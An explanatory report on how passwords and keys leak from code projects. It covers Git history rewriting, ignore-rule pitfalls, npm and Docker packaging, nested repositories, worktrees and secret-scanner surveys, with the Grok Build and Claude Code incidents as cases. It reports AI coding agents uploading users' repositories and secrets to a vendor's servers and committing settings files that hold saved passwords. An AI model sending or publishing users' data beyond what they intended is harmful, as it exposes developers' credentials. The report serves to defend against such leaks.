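On 13 July, soon after the analysis appeared, Grok Build stopped uploading repositories. cereblab ran the same version six more times and saw no storage uploads. The program had not changed, but xAI's server was now sending it an instruction to leave repository uploads off. Another developer saw the same instruction on his account. A change on the server can protect people who never install updates, but the company can reverse it without their noticing. The Hacker News cites a separate analysis that found the upload code still present in version 0.2.99.

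Musk promised the same day that xAI would "completely and utterly" delete all user data uploaded until then. The company said it never retained code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements, which are mostly for businesses, and pointed consumers to a privacy command in the program. cereblab tested the command and found that it controlled whether xAI kept the data but did not stop the program from sending it.

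Two days later xAI published Grok Build's source code. CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* reports that the company acknowledged retaining data by default in the early beta for users without a zero-data-retention agreement. The company said that it had ended this on 12 July and had always respected the choice of users who disabled uploads in the program. This last claim is hard to reconcile with cereblab's test unless the company meant a setting other than "Improve the model". The commenter who found the 339 log entries also found an option in a local configuration file that did block repository uploads, though few users would have had a reason to look for it.

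Willison looked through the published code and found remnants of the upload feature, including a function that now only returns an error. Tech Dev Notes lists a 17 July release that can still upload session records if the user has enabled usage reporting, but the entry doesn't indicate that these include the repository. Outsiders can now inspect the program for such features, but they can't inspect xAI's servers in the same way. TNW noted that no independent audit had confirmed the deletion.

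The company has explained little else. Musk said that keeping some data helped with debugging. The newsletter writer Gergely objected in *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that commit history and .env files don't help with debugging. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* reported that it was still unclear in July how many users the uploads had affected, how long xAI had stored the data and whether anyone had looked at it. CyberInsider added that xAI had not said whether it would notify the people affected.

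### What rewriting history can undo

A developer who finds an old key in a repository can remove it by rewriting the history. A tool replaces each commit that includes the file containing the key with a copy that leaves the file out. Each commit's hash depends on its contents and on the commit before it, so all later commits get new hashes too. The developer then overwrites the project's history on GitHub with the new one. In the example, this would replace every commit from Monday onwards, and anyone who cloned the project afterwards would not get the key.

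Rewriting the commit history to remove a secret would not change the copies that other people already have. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that the old commits may remain accessible in clones and forks, in GitHub's cached pages, and through pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. If a colleague had forked the project, the developer would have to ask them to clean up or delete the fork. If a stranger had forked it, GitHub would not supply contact details.

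According to GitHub's guidance for its public site, support staff remove the cached pages and the references in pull requests only if they decide that rotating the credentials would not deal with the risk. The owner of an ordinary API key can nearly always rotate it, so a request to erase one is likely to fail. When a company runs GitHub's software on its own servers, the site administrator does this work. The system cannot completely purge the data there while any branch, pull request or fork still refers to the commit.

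Other hosting services have similar complications. Bitbucket keeps references to old commits to display merged pull requests, and Atlassian's *Maintain a Git repository* tells users to contact support to remove them. Clones don't include these references, so a developer who checks a clean local copy could miss them. GitLab's documentation for version 17.6 says one method of purging files is unsuitable for passwords and keys because file contents stay visible in a cache, and it directs users to a different method. The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?* points out that deleting the whole project does not solve the problem either, because clones and forks can survive.

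Rewriting the history also forces everyone on the project to replace their clones or repair them carefully. If someone updates an old clone in the usual way and pushes it, the key goes back into the shared history. The new hashes break tools that refer to particular commits, and digital signatures on the rewritten commits are no longer valid. GitHub also points out that people with older clones will notice that the histories no longer match, and that the difference can lead them to the data the developer wanted to hide.

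Rewriting history still makes sense for information that nobody can replace, such as customers' personal details, because fewer people will come across it in future, even if some copies survive.

### Why rotation comes first

GitHub advises revoking or rotating a committed password or key before doing anything else, and says this may be enough on its own. Revocation takes effect at the service that accepts the key, so every copy stops working at once, even those the owner doesn't know about. In the example, the payment company would reject Monday's key whether someone found it in the fork, in a clone or in a bundle on xAI's servers. The developer would put the new key in the .env file, which Wednesday's pattern keeps out of ordinary commits.

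Rotating the key before rewriting history matters because a rewrite takes time to coordinate, and an unrevoked key works throughout. Once the key has been rotated, it matters little that the rewrite might draw attention to the old one. DeployHQ advises treating any committed secret as compromised whether or not the rewrite succeeds.

Grok Build's users were in a similar position because they could not check whether xAI had deleted their data. The Hacker News advised them to rotate every credential that the agent had read or that was in a tracked file, as well as any in the commit history, even ones they had since deleted. Axios pointed out that deleting the uploads would not undo the exposure.

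Many owners of leaked secrets never take this step. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting secrets, retested leaked secrets that it had confirmed were valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

GitGuardian has a commercial interest in the problem, but its measurement is simple because a service either accepts a secret or rejects it. The retest shows that a coding agent searching commits from 2022 could find keys that still work. It doesn't show how many owners had deleted the file and assumed that was enough, or how many never learned of the leak.

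## Ignore rules that miss the file

The developer in the payment-key example wrote a correct rule two days too late. Other rules are in place from the start but still miss the file, because the pattern doesn't match its name or the rule exists on only one computer. Coding agents also create files, sometimes with secrets in them, and a developer who doesn't know about such a file is unlikely to have written a rule for it.

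### How Git matches and ranks rules

In a .gitignore file, a pattern without a slash, such as `.env`, matches anything with exactly that name in the .gitignore's folder and every folder below it. A slash at the beginning or in the middle makes the pattern a path that starts from the .gitignore's folder, so `/local.json` matches only a file directly in that folder. A slash at the end limits the pattern to folders. An asterisk stands for any characters except a slash, so `*.pem` matches every file name ending in .pem, a common format for private keys.

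A pattern that starts with an exclamation mark brings back a file that another pattern excluded. This doesn't work if Git has excluded the whole folder the file is in, because Git saves time by not looking inside excluded folders.

Several ignore lists can apply to the same file, and Git's manual ranks them. Patterns the user supplies with a command rank first, though few commands accept them. The project's .gitignore files rank second, and the one closest to the file outranks those in the folders above. A private list in the repository's hidden folder ranks third. The user's own list, which covers all their projects on the computer, ranks last. Git follows the highest-ranking list that has a matching pattern, and if several patterns in that list match, it follows the last one.

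A pattern for .env near the top of a .gitignore file therefore doesn't guarantee that Git ignores .env, because a later line or a second .gitignore deeper in the project can reverse the pattern.

### Where rules go wrong

Suppose the .gitignore in a project's top folder contains these lines, in this order:

```
.env
*.pem
!test.pem
secrets/
!secrets/example.txt
/local.json
```

One developer on the project also has a rule in their user-wide ignore list for `.claude/settings.local.json`, a settings file that Claude Code creates. The table shows what Git does when someone adds the whole project folder to the next commit.

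| File | Rule that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `.env`, new | `.env` | Git leaves it out |
| `api/.env`, new | `.env` | Git leaves it out |
| `web/.env`, committed last year | None, because Git tracks the file | Git records any changes to it |
| `.env.production`, new | None | Git adds it |
| `deploy/test.pem`, new | `!test.pem` | Git adds it |
| `secrets/example.txt`, new | `secrets/` | Git leaves it out, despite the exception |
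| `api/local.json`, new | None, because `/local.json` covers only the top folder | Git adds it |
| `.claude/settings.local.json`, new, on that developer's laptop | The developer's own list | Git leaves it out |
| The same file, new, on a laptop without that rule | None | Git adds it |

The tracked file, `web/.env`, is the most misleading case because the .gitignore has a correct rule for .env, and that rule works elsewhere in the project. It won't apply to this file until someone tells Git to stop tracking it, which Git can do without deleting that person's copy. The next commit then records the file as removed. Colleagues who fetch that commit may lose the file from their working folders, so it helps to warn them. The old versions stay in the commit history.

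Many web frameworks read several settings files, with names such as `.env.local` and `.env.production`, and the production file is likely to hold the most valuable keys. The pattern `.env` matches none of these variants. The pattern `.env*` matches all of them, along with backup copies such as `.env.old`, but it also excludes `.env.example`, a template with dummy values that teams usually want to share. Even `.env*` misses a file named `production.env`. A list that omits one name is the kind of unnoticed error that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

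The exception `!test.pem` is too broad. It was presumably meant to share one dummy key for the project's tests. But the pattern has no slash, so it exempts every file of that name in the project, including a real key that someone saves as `test.pem` in the deploy folder. Writing the full path to the dummy key would have avoided this.

The failed exception for `secrets/example.txt` is harmless in itself, because it keeps back a file that the team wanted to publish. The risk comes from the workarounds. A user can force the ignored file into a commit, and Git then tracks it. If someone later replaces the file's dummy values with real ones, Git will record them. A user can also ignore the folder's contents instead of the folder itself. Exceptions then work, but a broad one can include real secrets.

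Rules in a developer's personal ignore list apply only to that developer. The list is meant for files that don't concern anyone else, such as a text editor's backups, and rules that everyone needs belong in the project's .gitignore. A developer who puts .env in the personal list sees the rule work and gets no sign that colleagues lack it. The personal list also has the lowest precedence. If a team shares its Claude Code configuration by adding a .gitignore exception for everything inside the .claude folder, that exception overrides the developer's personal rule for the settings file.

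Programs that package code for other people have their own ignore lists. npm, the tool for publishing to the main public collection of JavaScript packages, uses a file called .npmignore, or the project's .gitignore if there is no .npmignore. Once a developer creates an .npmignore, perhaps only to leave some test files out of the package, npm stops using the .gitignore next to it and can publish a .env file that Git still ignores. npm doesn't use the developer's user-wide Git ignore list in either case.

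When Docker builds a container image, which bundles an application with the system files it needs, it reads a .dockerignore file. The format resembles .gitignore's, but a plain `.env` line covers only the top folder, so copying that line from .gitignore would leave `api/.env` unprotected.

### Commands that Claude Code saves

In the worked example, `.claude/settings.local.json` stands out because nobody decided to put a secret in it. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves an allow rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt in later sessions. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), the rule is sometimes a general pattern and sometimes one exact command. If an exact command contains a password, Claude Code saves the password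 in the settings file in plain text.

A password can easily end up in a command. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks Claude Code to take a quick look at a test database. Claude proposes a command that includes the password from the project's configuration, because the database requires it, and the developer permanently approves the command. That approval saves the command to disk, so if the password came from an ignored .env file, there is now a second copy that the .env rule doesn't cover.

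Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists a user settings file for Claude Code, a project file, a local file and one that an organisation deploys to its staff. Teams commit the project file so that everyone works with the same configuration. The local file is for one person's choices and should stay on that person's machine. To keep it there, Claude Code adds it to the developer's user-wide Git ignore list, not the project's own .gitignore, the first time it writes the file in a Git repository.

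That kind of rule does not travel with the project, and Cornelißen lists three situations that it misses. First, if Claude Code creates the file in an ordinary folder and the developer later turns the folder into a repository, the rule may be missing. Second, the rule may be missing on another computer. A clone doesn't include untracked files, so this matters mainly when someone copies the whole folder or when the file is already in the repository. Third, someone may have already committed the file. Git then tracks it, so each newly approved command changes a tracked file, and the next commit can publish that change without warning.

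### What Apiiro found on GitHub

Apiiro, which sells software security products, searched public GitHub repositories for this file between 1 and 3 November 2026. It found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories. About 1.1% of the copies (1,122) contained at least one secret, and together these held 1,379 different secrets.

Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it had the format of a known provider's keys, or if it was a password or token next to the address of a public server. An AI reviewer also had to agree. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), a Japanese account of the study, reports that 636 of the secrets met the first condition and 743 the second. This definition excludes a password for a database on a company's internal network, even though an intruder already inside could use it.

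Apiiro did not try any of the secrets or connect to any of the servers, so the study doesn't show how many were valid. One company that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had been live. The rest could include expired keys and passwords for databases that no longer exist.

The largest group was 379 database passwords. There were also 225 keys and tokens for Supabase, a service that hosts databases, 43 logins for public servers, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. The files' owners included 63 organisations, most of them software companies. Apiiro's most serious examples were a database vendor's administrator cloud key and the owner password for a database of medical records. Either would let a stranger do far more than read one project's code, if it still worked.

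Few owners seem to have noticed. Every file with a secret was still on its repository's default branch, the version that visitors see first. Half of the repositories had contained the file for at least 217 days, and 118 for more than a year. A secret may have entered its file after the file first appeared, because Claude Code adds rules over time. Apiiro found a secret in one in ten files larger than 8 KB, but in fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes, which fits this gradual build-up.

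Apiiro reproduced the behavior with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributes it to the Claude Code program, not the model. Apiiro also compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code wrote approved commands in full to a project file by default. Agents that keep approvals elsewhere may still store secrets on the developer's disk, but those copies are less likely to end up in a commit.

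The 1.1% figure covers only files that were already public. It isn't an estimate of how many Claude Code users have a secret in their settings file, because most settings files presumably never leave the user's machine. People who publish the file may be less careful than others about what they approve, or they may work on practice projects that contain little of value.

Before Apiiro's study, UpGuard, another security company, had collected 18,470 Claude configuration files from public GitHub repositories to see which permissions developers were granting. It wrote that such files would normally be in a developer's .gitignore, "though they do not contain credentials or other inherently sensitive data". UpGuard was describing what the files are for and did not report searching them for secrets. If Apiiro's rate applied to that collection, about 200 of the files would have contained a secret.

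### Files, secrets and repositories

Apiiro also looked beyond the current copies of the local settings file. Its results use three different units, which is easy to overlook:

| Where Apiiro looked | Files or repositories with secrets | Different secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,122 of 104,185 files | 1,379 |
| Older versions of that file in commit history | 509 repositories | 734 more |
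| Shared project settings file | 298 of 76,011 files | Part of the total below |
| All of these, plus saved conversations with agents and similar files | 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

Several news reports mistook Apiiro's count of files for a count of secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and another 1,160 elsewhere. Those add up to 2,282, but Apiiro's total is 2,539, which requires 1,379 secrets in the local files, so 1,122 must be the number of files. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) makes the same mistake when it refers to roughly 1,100 exposed secrets.

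The mistake makes the leak look somewhat smaller than it was and hides how the secrets were spread across files. An affected file held only 1.2 secrets on average, so most owners leaked one password in one saved command.

The 734 secrets in older versions did not appear in any current copy, usually because someone had deleted the file. Apiiro also found 211 forks, or copies, of 74 repositories that contained the same secrets as the originals.

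Subtracting the first two rows from the total leaves 426 secrets in the shared settings and saved conversations. The shared settings file is harder to protect with ignore rules because teams commit it deliberately, and ignoring it would defeat its purpose. The only remedy for that file is to keep secrets out of it.

### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, responded on the forum Hacker News on 7 November. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reproduces his comment. Cherny wrote that Claude Code had never removed secrets from what it saves and that Anthropic was looking into how to prevent this. On how the files became public, he argued that Claude Code automatically ignores the local settings file when it creates it, "so in this case the files were manually created and checked in".

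Apiiro, however, concludes that Claude itself often commits the file. It traced 1,105 of the repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit listing Claude as a co-author had changed the file. Claude Code normally adds this credit to commits it helps make.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Apiiro counted any change to the file, not only the commit that first added it. A developer might have made the first mistake by committing a harmless version by hand, as Cherny supposes. Git would then have tracked the file despite the ignore rule, and Claude could have published a password by committing newly saved commands along with the rest of its work. Counting who first committed the file in each repository would help show how often this happened.

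The co-author credit shows that Claude took part in a commit, but not whether the developer had asked for that file to be included. It therefore doesn't establish TechSpot's claim that Claude Code often commits changes to the file without the user taking any action. Developers can also turn the credit off, so Claude may have helped commit the file in some of the other 566 repositories.

Cherny's explanation also relies on the automatic rule working. It does not cover a folder that becomes a repository later, where the developer may add everything to the first commit without forcing anything. According to TechSpot, some users reported that Claude Code sometimes failed to add the rule. The first bug report about saved secrets dates from 11 August 2025. A bot closed it in January as "not planned" after 60 days without activity, and Apiiro says three later reports got no reply from Anthropic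 either.

Claude Code's own instructions offer little help when the model commits files. Cornelißen notes that they warn the model about .env and credentials.json, but not about Claude Code's settings file. Adding that file to the warning would be easy, but the model could still overlook a written instruction.

Cherny also said that permission rules are "old hat" and that everyone should use auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. He called it safer. It also removes most of the prompts that lead to saved commands, which should slow the build-up of new secrets. But it doesn't remove the secrets that Claude Code has already saved, and it still asks the developer about some commands. Another commenter pointed out that a sensitive command could end up in the file that way too. Cherny replied "good catch" and said that Anthropic planned to try changes to auto mode to catch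 such cases, but he gave no date.

He also advised developers, whichever agent they use, to turn on secret scanning, which searches code for passwords and keys. Apiiro had tested two widely used scanners on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. Running both would have flagged about four files in five, while either one alone would have missed between 43% and 50%.

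The scanners do well with keys that have a recognisable prefix followed by random characters, but they can miss a database password that a person made up, because it looks like any other word in a command. Cherny said Anthropic was also considering basic secret scanning inside Claude Code, which would have the same difficulty if it relied on known key formats. Unlike a scanner that works on finished files, though, Claude Code handles the command before saving it, so it could have the model check whether one of the words is a password.

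For files that are already public, Apiiro, like GitHub, recommends rotation as the first step, and says to rotate every secret the file has ever contained. The developer can then stop Git from tracking the file and add it to the project's own .gitignore. Cornelißen suggests checking the file even if it has never been committed, because malicious software on the machine could read it. Deleting a saved command may not remove every copy from the disk, because Claude Code keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files, according to Anthropic.

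Developers can also avoid the problem when they approve a command. If the command refers to an environment variable, the saved rule contains the variable's name, not its value. Approving a general pattern also keeps the password out of the file, but it lets the agent run a wider range of commands without asking.

### The same file in npm packages

Lakera, an AI security company owned by Check Point, had found the same settings file in published npm packages about half a year earlier. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* credits a LinkedIn post by Kirill Efimov, who first noticed the files there. Lakera then scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428 of them, slightly under 1%. Of these files, 33, in 30 packages, contained credentials.

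TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) calls these credentials live. Lakera's own wording is weaker, since a file can contain a credential that no longer works. If the 33 secrets were valid, Lakera's result is stronger in that respect than Apiiro's much larger count, where the validity of nearly every secret is unknown.

About one in 13 of the settings files in Lakera's study contained a credential, compared with roughly one in 93 in Apiiro's. Lakera's figure rests on only 33 files, and the two companies may have counted different things as credentials, so the difference is not a reliable measure of how careless each group is. People who publish npm packages also probably use more tokens in their daily work than the average owner of a public repository, since many public repositories hold student exercises or abandoned experiments.

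npm matters here because it makes Cherny's main defence irrelevant. Claude Code's automatic rule can work exactly as intended, with the settings file untracked and absent from GitHub, and npm can still publish it from the developer's disk. SecurityBrief's *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (2026) explains that the package can include the file unless the developer excludes it through .npmignore or the package's configuration. Someone who checked only the project's GitHub page would find nothing wrong.

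A rule in the project's .gitignore would have been enough for packages without an .npmignore, because npm falls back on .gitignore. It is safer to list the files that npm should include in the package's configuration. npm then leaves out nearly everything else, including settings files that the developer has never heard of.

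## Nested repositories, submodules and worktrees

A .gitignore file applies within one repository, but a project folder often contains several. A rule that keeps a secrets file out of commits in one repository has no effect in the others, while an agent started in the project folder can open files in all of them.

### How one repository ends up inside another

A submodule is a repository that another repository includes on purpose. According to Git's submodule manual, developers use submodules to build on someone else's library while keeping its history separate, or to split a large project into parts. The outer repository stores the identifier of the submodule commit to use and a settings file with the submodule's location, but not the submodule's files. The submodule has its own commit history and .gitignore.

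When someone clones the outer repository, Git leaves the submodule folders empty unless asked to fill them. Once Git has downloaded a submodule, it usually keeps the submodule's history inside the outer repository's hidden folder. The history stays there even after someone deletes the submodule from the project, so that Git can return to older versions without another download. A key committed to a submodule years ago can therefore remain on a laptop after the submodule is deleted, until someone removes the stored history by hand.

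A developer can also clone a repository into a subfolder of another without registering it as a submodule. If they then add the whole outer folder to a commit, Git records only a pointer to the inner repository's current commit. Since 2017, Git has warned in this situation that clones of the outer repository won't contain the inner one's contents "and will not know how to obtain it".

*How to disable Git from automatically identifying and managing embedded git repositories* (Hamano, 2021) recommends listing the inner folder in an ignore file so that the outer Git leaves it alone. Hamano, who maintains Git, keeps a second copy of Git's source code in a folder inside the first. He hides it with his private ignore list because the arrangement is "nobody else's business". The inner repository's files and history remain on his disk. Someone who checks a project's .gitignore wouldn't learn of a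 repository that a colleague has hidden this way.

Coding agents give developers another reason to nest repositories. In the forum thread *Agent Grep/Glob tools return zero results for nested Git repository directories*, a Cursor user describes an application made of several modules, each in its own repository. To give the agent the same instructions for all of them, the user created a top-level repository for the instructions and cloned every module into it.

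### A parent folder with two repositories

A team that copies this layout might have a `shop` folder that is a repository for agent instructions. Inside it are two more repositories, `web` and `payments`, each with a .env file that contains live keys. The .gitignore in `web` lists .env, but `payments` has no such rule. The .gitignore in `shop` lists .env and both inner folders.

The .env rule in `shop` has no effect in `payments`, even though `payments` is inside `shop`, because Git looks for .gitignore files only up to the top folder of the repository it is working in. When a colleague made the first commit in `payments`, it included the .env file.

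| Program | `web/.env` | `payments/.env` |
|---|---|---|
| Git, run in `web` | Ignores it | Outside this repository |
| Git, run in `payments` | Outside this repository | Tracks it and stores its old versions |
| Git, run in `shop` | Skips the whole folder | Skips the whole folder |
| Secret scan of the commit history of `shop` | Cannot find it | Cannot find it |
| Agent started in `shop`, with shell access and no read restrictions | Can read it | Can read it and its old versions |

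The scan would correctly report `shop` as clean but would miss all of the team's keys. Registering the inner repositories as submodules wouldn't change this, because the outer history would then contain only their commit identifiers. A scan of the history of `payments` could find its key. The key in `web` isn't in any commit history, so only a scan of the files on disk could find it.

### Where an agent's project begins

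Agent programs must find where a project begins to load its settings and instructions. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains that Codex searches upward from the folder it is running in until it reaches one that contains a .git entry. It treats that folder as the project root and loads the settings files between there and the starting folder. Users can choose other markers or turn off the upward search. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex finds instruction files in a similar way, but checks only the current folder if it finds no root.

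If a developer starts Codex in `shop`, it doesn't load the settings in `payments` at startup. If they start it in `payments`, it doesn't load the settings in `shop`, because the upward search stops at `payments`, which has its own `.git` folder. Restrictions that a team puts in the parent folder therefore wouldn't apply when someone opened a single module. Restrictions in the user's own Codex settings aren't tied to one repository.

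The project root also doesn't limit what Codex can read. OpenAI notes that some environments keep the .git folder read-only while the agent can write elsewhere in the project. That protects the stored history from changes, but the agent can still read any old keys it contains.

Anthropic describes Claude Code's project root as the folder where the session started. If a session starts in `shop`, both inner repositories are inside that folder, so Manual mode's prompt for files outside it wouldn't appear when the agent opened either .env file. Anthropic's guide to worktrees doesn't cover how Claude Code's search tools treat .gitignore files in nested repositories.

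### Which nested ignore files search tools read

Search tools have their own rules for which folders an ignore file covers. By default, ripgrep, a search program that some agents use, applies a .gitignore from a parent folder only if that folder belongs to the same Git repository, as Git does.

Until March 2026, Codex's file picker menu applied .gitignore files from every parent folder, even those outside the repository (fcoury, 2026, *fix(core): scope file search gitignore to repository context*). A broad rule in someone's home folder could hide ordinary project files from the menu, although paths typed by hand still worked. OpenAI accepted a one-line fix. The picker now applies .gitignore only inside a Git repository, so a .gitignore in an ordinary folder no longer hides anything from the menu. The fix doesn't affect which files the agent can open.

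Cursor's search tools had the opposite problem and missed whole repositories. Its staff explained in *Agent Grep/Glob tools return zero results for nested Git repository directories* that the tools relied on the outer repository's Git data, so they found nested repositories only if these were registered as submodules. The read tool and the terminal could still reach the files. In June 2026, gregc reported in *Sub-repos are ignored in Cursor index* that the search didn't warn that it had skipped anything, but found a nested file when given the exact path. Staff later tested version 3.23.13 and found that the search tools now included nested repositories.

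Before that fix, a developer who tested `shop` by asking Cursor to search for a key would have got an empty result and might have concluded that the key was protected. As a workaround, Cursor's staff suggested telling the agent to search through the terminal. This helps the agent find code, but it replaces tools that check .cursorignore with shell commands, where only the sandbox enforces the file's rules.

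It is unclear whether the fix also covers folders that the outer .gitignore excludes, as in `shop`. The staff member who tested the fix didn't mention ignored folders. In *Glob and Grep tools cannot search gitignored directories*, a user of an earlier version complained that the search tools skipped such a folder even when given its path.

Cursor also has a setting for whether .cursorignore files in parent folders apply to the folder a developer has opened. Its staff confirmed in *Parent .cursorignore above workspace root affect Agent file access* that the agent's file tools apply them whatever the setting. Shell commands follow different logic and could still reach the files. This behavior helps protect secrets, since a .cursorignore in `shop` would still restrict the file tools when someone opened only `payments`. But Cursor considers it a bug and could fix it, so a team is better off with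 a .cursorignore in each repository.

Google's coding tool Antigravity uses .gitignore to restrict its terminal sandbox. In *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, UglyBagOfMostlyWater reports that sandboxed commands couldn't open anything listed in the top-level .gitignore, but that the sandbox didn't check .gitignore files in subfolders. If so, the rule in `web` would not stop a command run in `shop` from opening `web`'s .env file. Google's reply didn't confirm the detail about subfolders, and another user who tried a workaround from the thread found that the sandbox still blocked their tools.

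The restriction also blocked installed libraries the project needed to run, because developers normally list those in .gitignore too. One of UglyBagOfMostlyWater's workarounds was to disable the lines in .gitignore between commits. Anyone who forgets to restore them could commit the secrets file.

Other search tools use .gitignore only to reduce noise. uinstinct (2025) proposed that the search tool in Continue, another coding agent, take patterns from the nearest .gitignore and skip any exceptions in it. The aim was to avoid errors when a search returned too much text from folders of installed libraries.

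### Worktrees for parallel agents

A worktree is a second working copy of a repository that shares its history. Git's worktree manual gives the example of a developer who interrupts a large change to make an urgent fix in a temporary worktree, then deletes the worktree and goes back to the unfinished work. Developers now also use worktrees to run several agents at once without one overwriting another's edits.

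By default, Claude Code creates its worktrees inside the repository, in `.claude/worktrees/`. Anthropic recommends listing this folder in .gitignore so that worktree files don't show up as untracked. In *Ignore nested worktrees*, an entry in the database company MongoDB's task tracker, Pearce says the default location is a nuisance for Git and causes errors in a build tool.

Worktrees keep agents' edits separate but don't hide secrets from them. All worktrees of a repository share its stored history, so an agent in any of them can reach a key in an old commit. Claude Code blocks a worktree session from using its editing tools on the main copy or directing Git commands at it. The checks Anthropic lists for this don't cover reading, so an agent may still be able to open the main copy's .env file if the session's usual permissions allow it.

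When a developer permanently approves a command in a worktree, Claude Code normally saves the approval in the main copy's local settings file, where it applies to every worktree of the repository. If the command contained a password, deleting the worktree does not remove that password from the disk. On Windows and in a few other cases, Claude Code saves the approval in the worktree instead.

### Copying .env into each new worktree

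A new worktree contains only tracked files, so an ignored .env file is missing and the application may not start. To solve this, Anthropic's Claude Code copies ignored files listed in .worktreeinclude into each new worktree. This file uses the same pattern format as .gitignore, and Claude Code copies a file only if it matches a pattern and Git ignores it. A .env file that matches patterns in both files is therefore kept out of commits but copied into each new worktree.

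The .worktreeinclude file applies to every worktree that Claude Code creates with Git, including those for subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task. Anthropic's *claude ディレクトリを探索する*, the Japanese edition of its guide to Claude Code's project files, marks .worktreeinclude as a file to commit. One developer's decision to add it can therefore produce extra copies of the files it lists on every colleague's machine.

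Anthropic's example lists two .env files and a file of API credentials. Copying them into five worktrees adds 15 copies, for a total of 18 files. A deny rule with the full path of the original .env file doesn't match the copies. When the team rotates a key, someone also has to update every copy still in use.

Git may not ignore a copied file in the new worktree. By default, Claude Code creates a worktree from the latest main branch on the remote. If the developer has added .env to .gitignore but hasn't pushed that change, Git ignores the file in the main copy, and Claude Code copies it to the worktree. The worktree's .gitignore lacks the rule, so an agent that adds everything to a commit could include the secrets. Pushing the rule before creating any worktrees avoids this.

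How long the copies last depends on how the session ran and what it left behind:

| Worktree | When Claude Code removes it |
|---|---|
| Unnamed interactive session, no work left in it | Automatically, on exit |
| Named interactive session, or any with unfinished work | If the developer agrees when asked |
| Subagent that made no changes | Automatically, when the subagent finishes |
| Subagent that made changes | In a later periodic cleanup, if no work would be lost |
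| Non-interactive run started in a worktree | Not automatically; the developer has to remove it |

Automated scripts often use non-interactive runs, so their copies of .env could build up without anyone noticing.

Other products can also copy .env files into new worktrees. Conductor, an app for running several coding agents side by side, copies every file whose name begins with .env unless the project or the user specifies a different list. Claude Code is safer by default because it copies nothing until someone writes a .worktreeinclude file. Mux, Coder's agent program, uses a file called .muxignore, where the line `!.env` makes Mux copy the .env file into new worktrees. A developer used to other ignore files could easily mistake that line for protection.

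Codex can run a setup script in each new worktree to supply missing files, according to OpenAI's *Local environments*. According to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex worktrees need a runtime preflight for missing .env files*, the company's documentation now also describes .worktreeinclude.

The same post makes a good case for not copying the secrets at all. The user's new worktree had no .env file, so they reran the tests with three dummy values in place of the real settings, which was enough to check the code change. The post recommends committing a separate test settings file with no secrets, which Git then puts into every worktree without any copying option. Tests that contact a real service would still need a working key.

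## What surveys of leaked secrets measure

Most figures on leaked secrets come from scans of public GitHub repositories. These scans count secrets that someone has committed and pushed, so they find the cases where an ignore rule failed or never existed. They can't find a .env file that a rule has kept out of every commit, although a coding agent on the developer's laptop may be able to read it. The figures also depend on what the scanner recognises as a secret.

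### How a scanner recognises a secret

The simplest method is pattern matching. Many services issue keys in a fixed format, such as a short prefix followed by a set number of random characters, and a scanner can look for text in that format. It needs an up-to-date pattern for each service, and it can mistake a made-up key in a tutorial for a real one. Passwords have no fixed format, so scanners look for telltale words near them, which produces many false alarms. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) found that scanners flagged placeholders such as "testpassword" and "pwd", which is also the name of a shell command.

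Another method measures randomness, because most keys are random and ordinary words are not. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. A string of one repeated character scores 0, and a string in which 16 characters appear equally often scores 4. The score doesn't depend on the order of the characters, so a string of ordinary words can score as high as a random one. One scanner gave "ThisIsAReallyLongString" a slightly higher score than a random-looking mix of letters and digits. Scanners also flag the hashes that identify Git commits, which look random but aren't secret.

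Randomness tests can also reject real secrets, especially passwords that a person made up. *AssetHarvester* (2024) compared nine scanners on 2,114 database secrets, and each found fewer than 41%. A new tool that follows values through the code to where the program connects to a database found 90%.

The strongest evidence that a leaked secret works comes from a validity check, in which the scanner presents the secret to the service that issued it and the service accepts it. A rejected secret may still have worked when it leaked. Many secrets have no such check, including 46% of those that GitGuardian rated critical among its business customers, according to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian also estimates that about 10% of working secrets could do little harm, for example because they only open a test system.

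### Public GitHub in 2018

Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, ran the first large academic survey of leaked secrets. They looked for 15 kinds of API key and four kinds of private key, all with distinctive formats, and left out passwords, which are too hard to detect accurately. They monitored new files on public GitHub for nearly six months, until April 2018, and scanned a snapshot of about 3.4 million openly licensed repositories. They discarded matches that contained common English words or obvious sequences, and any match whose entropy was more than three standard deviations from the average for its kind.

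This left 201,642 different secrets, leaked in more than 100,000 repositories. Meli and colleagues call these secrets "valid", meaning only that the strings passed their filters. They never tried to use one, since that could have cost the owner money or exposed private data. They examined a sample of 240 in context and estimated that 89% of all the secrets were sensitive. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only Amazon keys and one type of private key, which had to stand in for the other 17 kinds.

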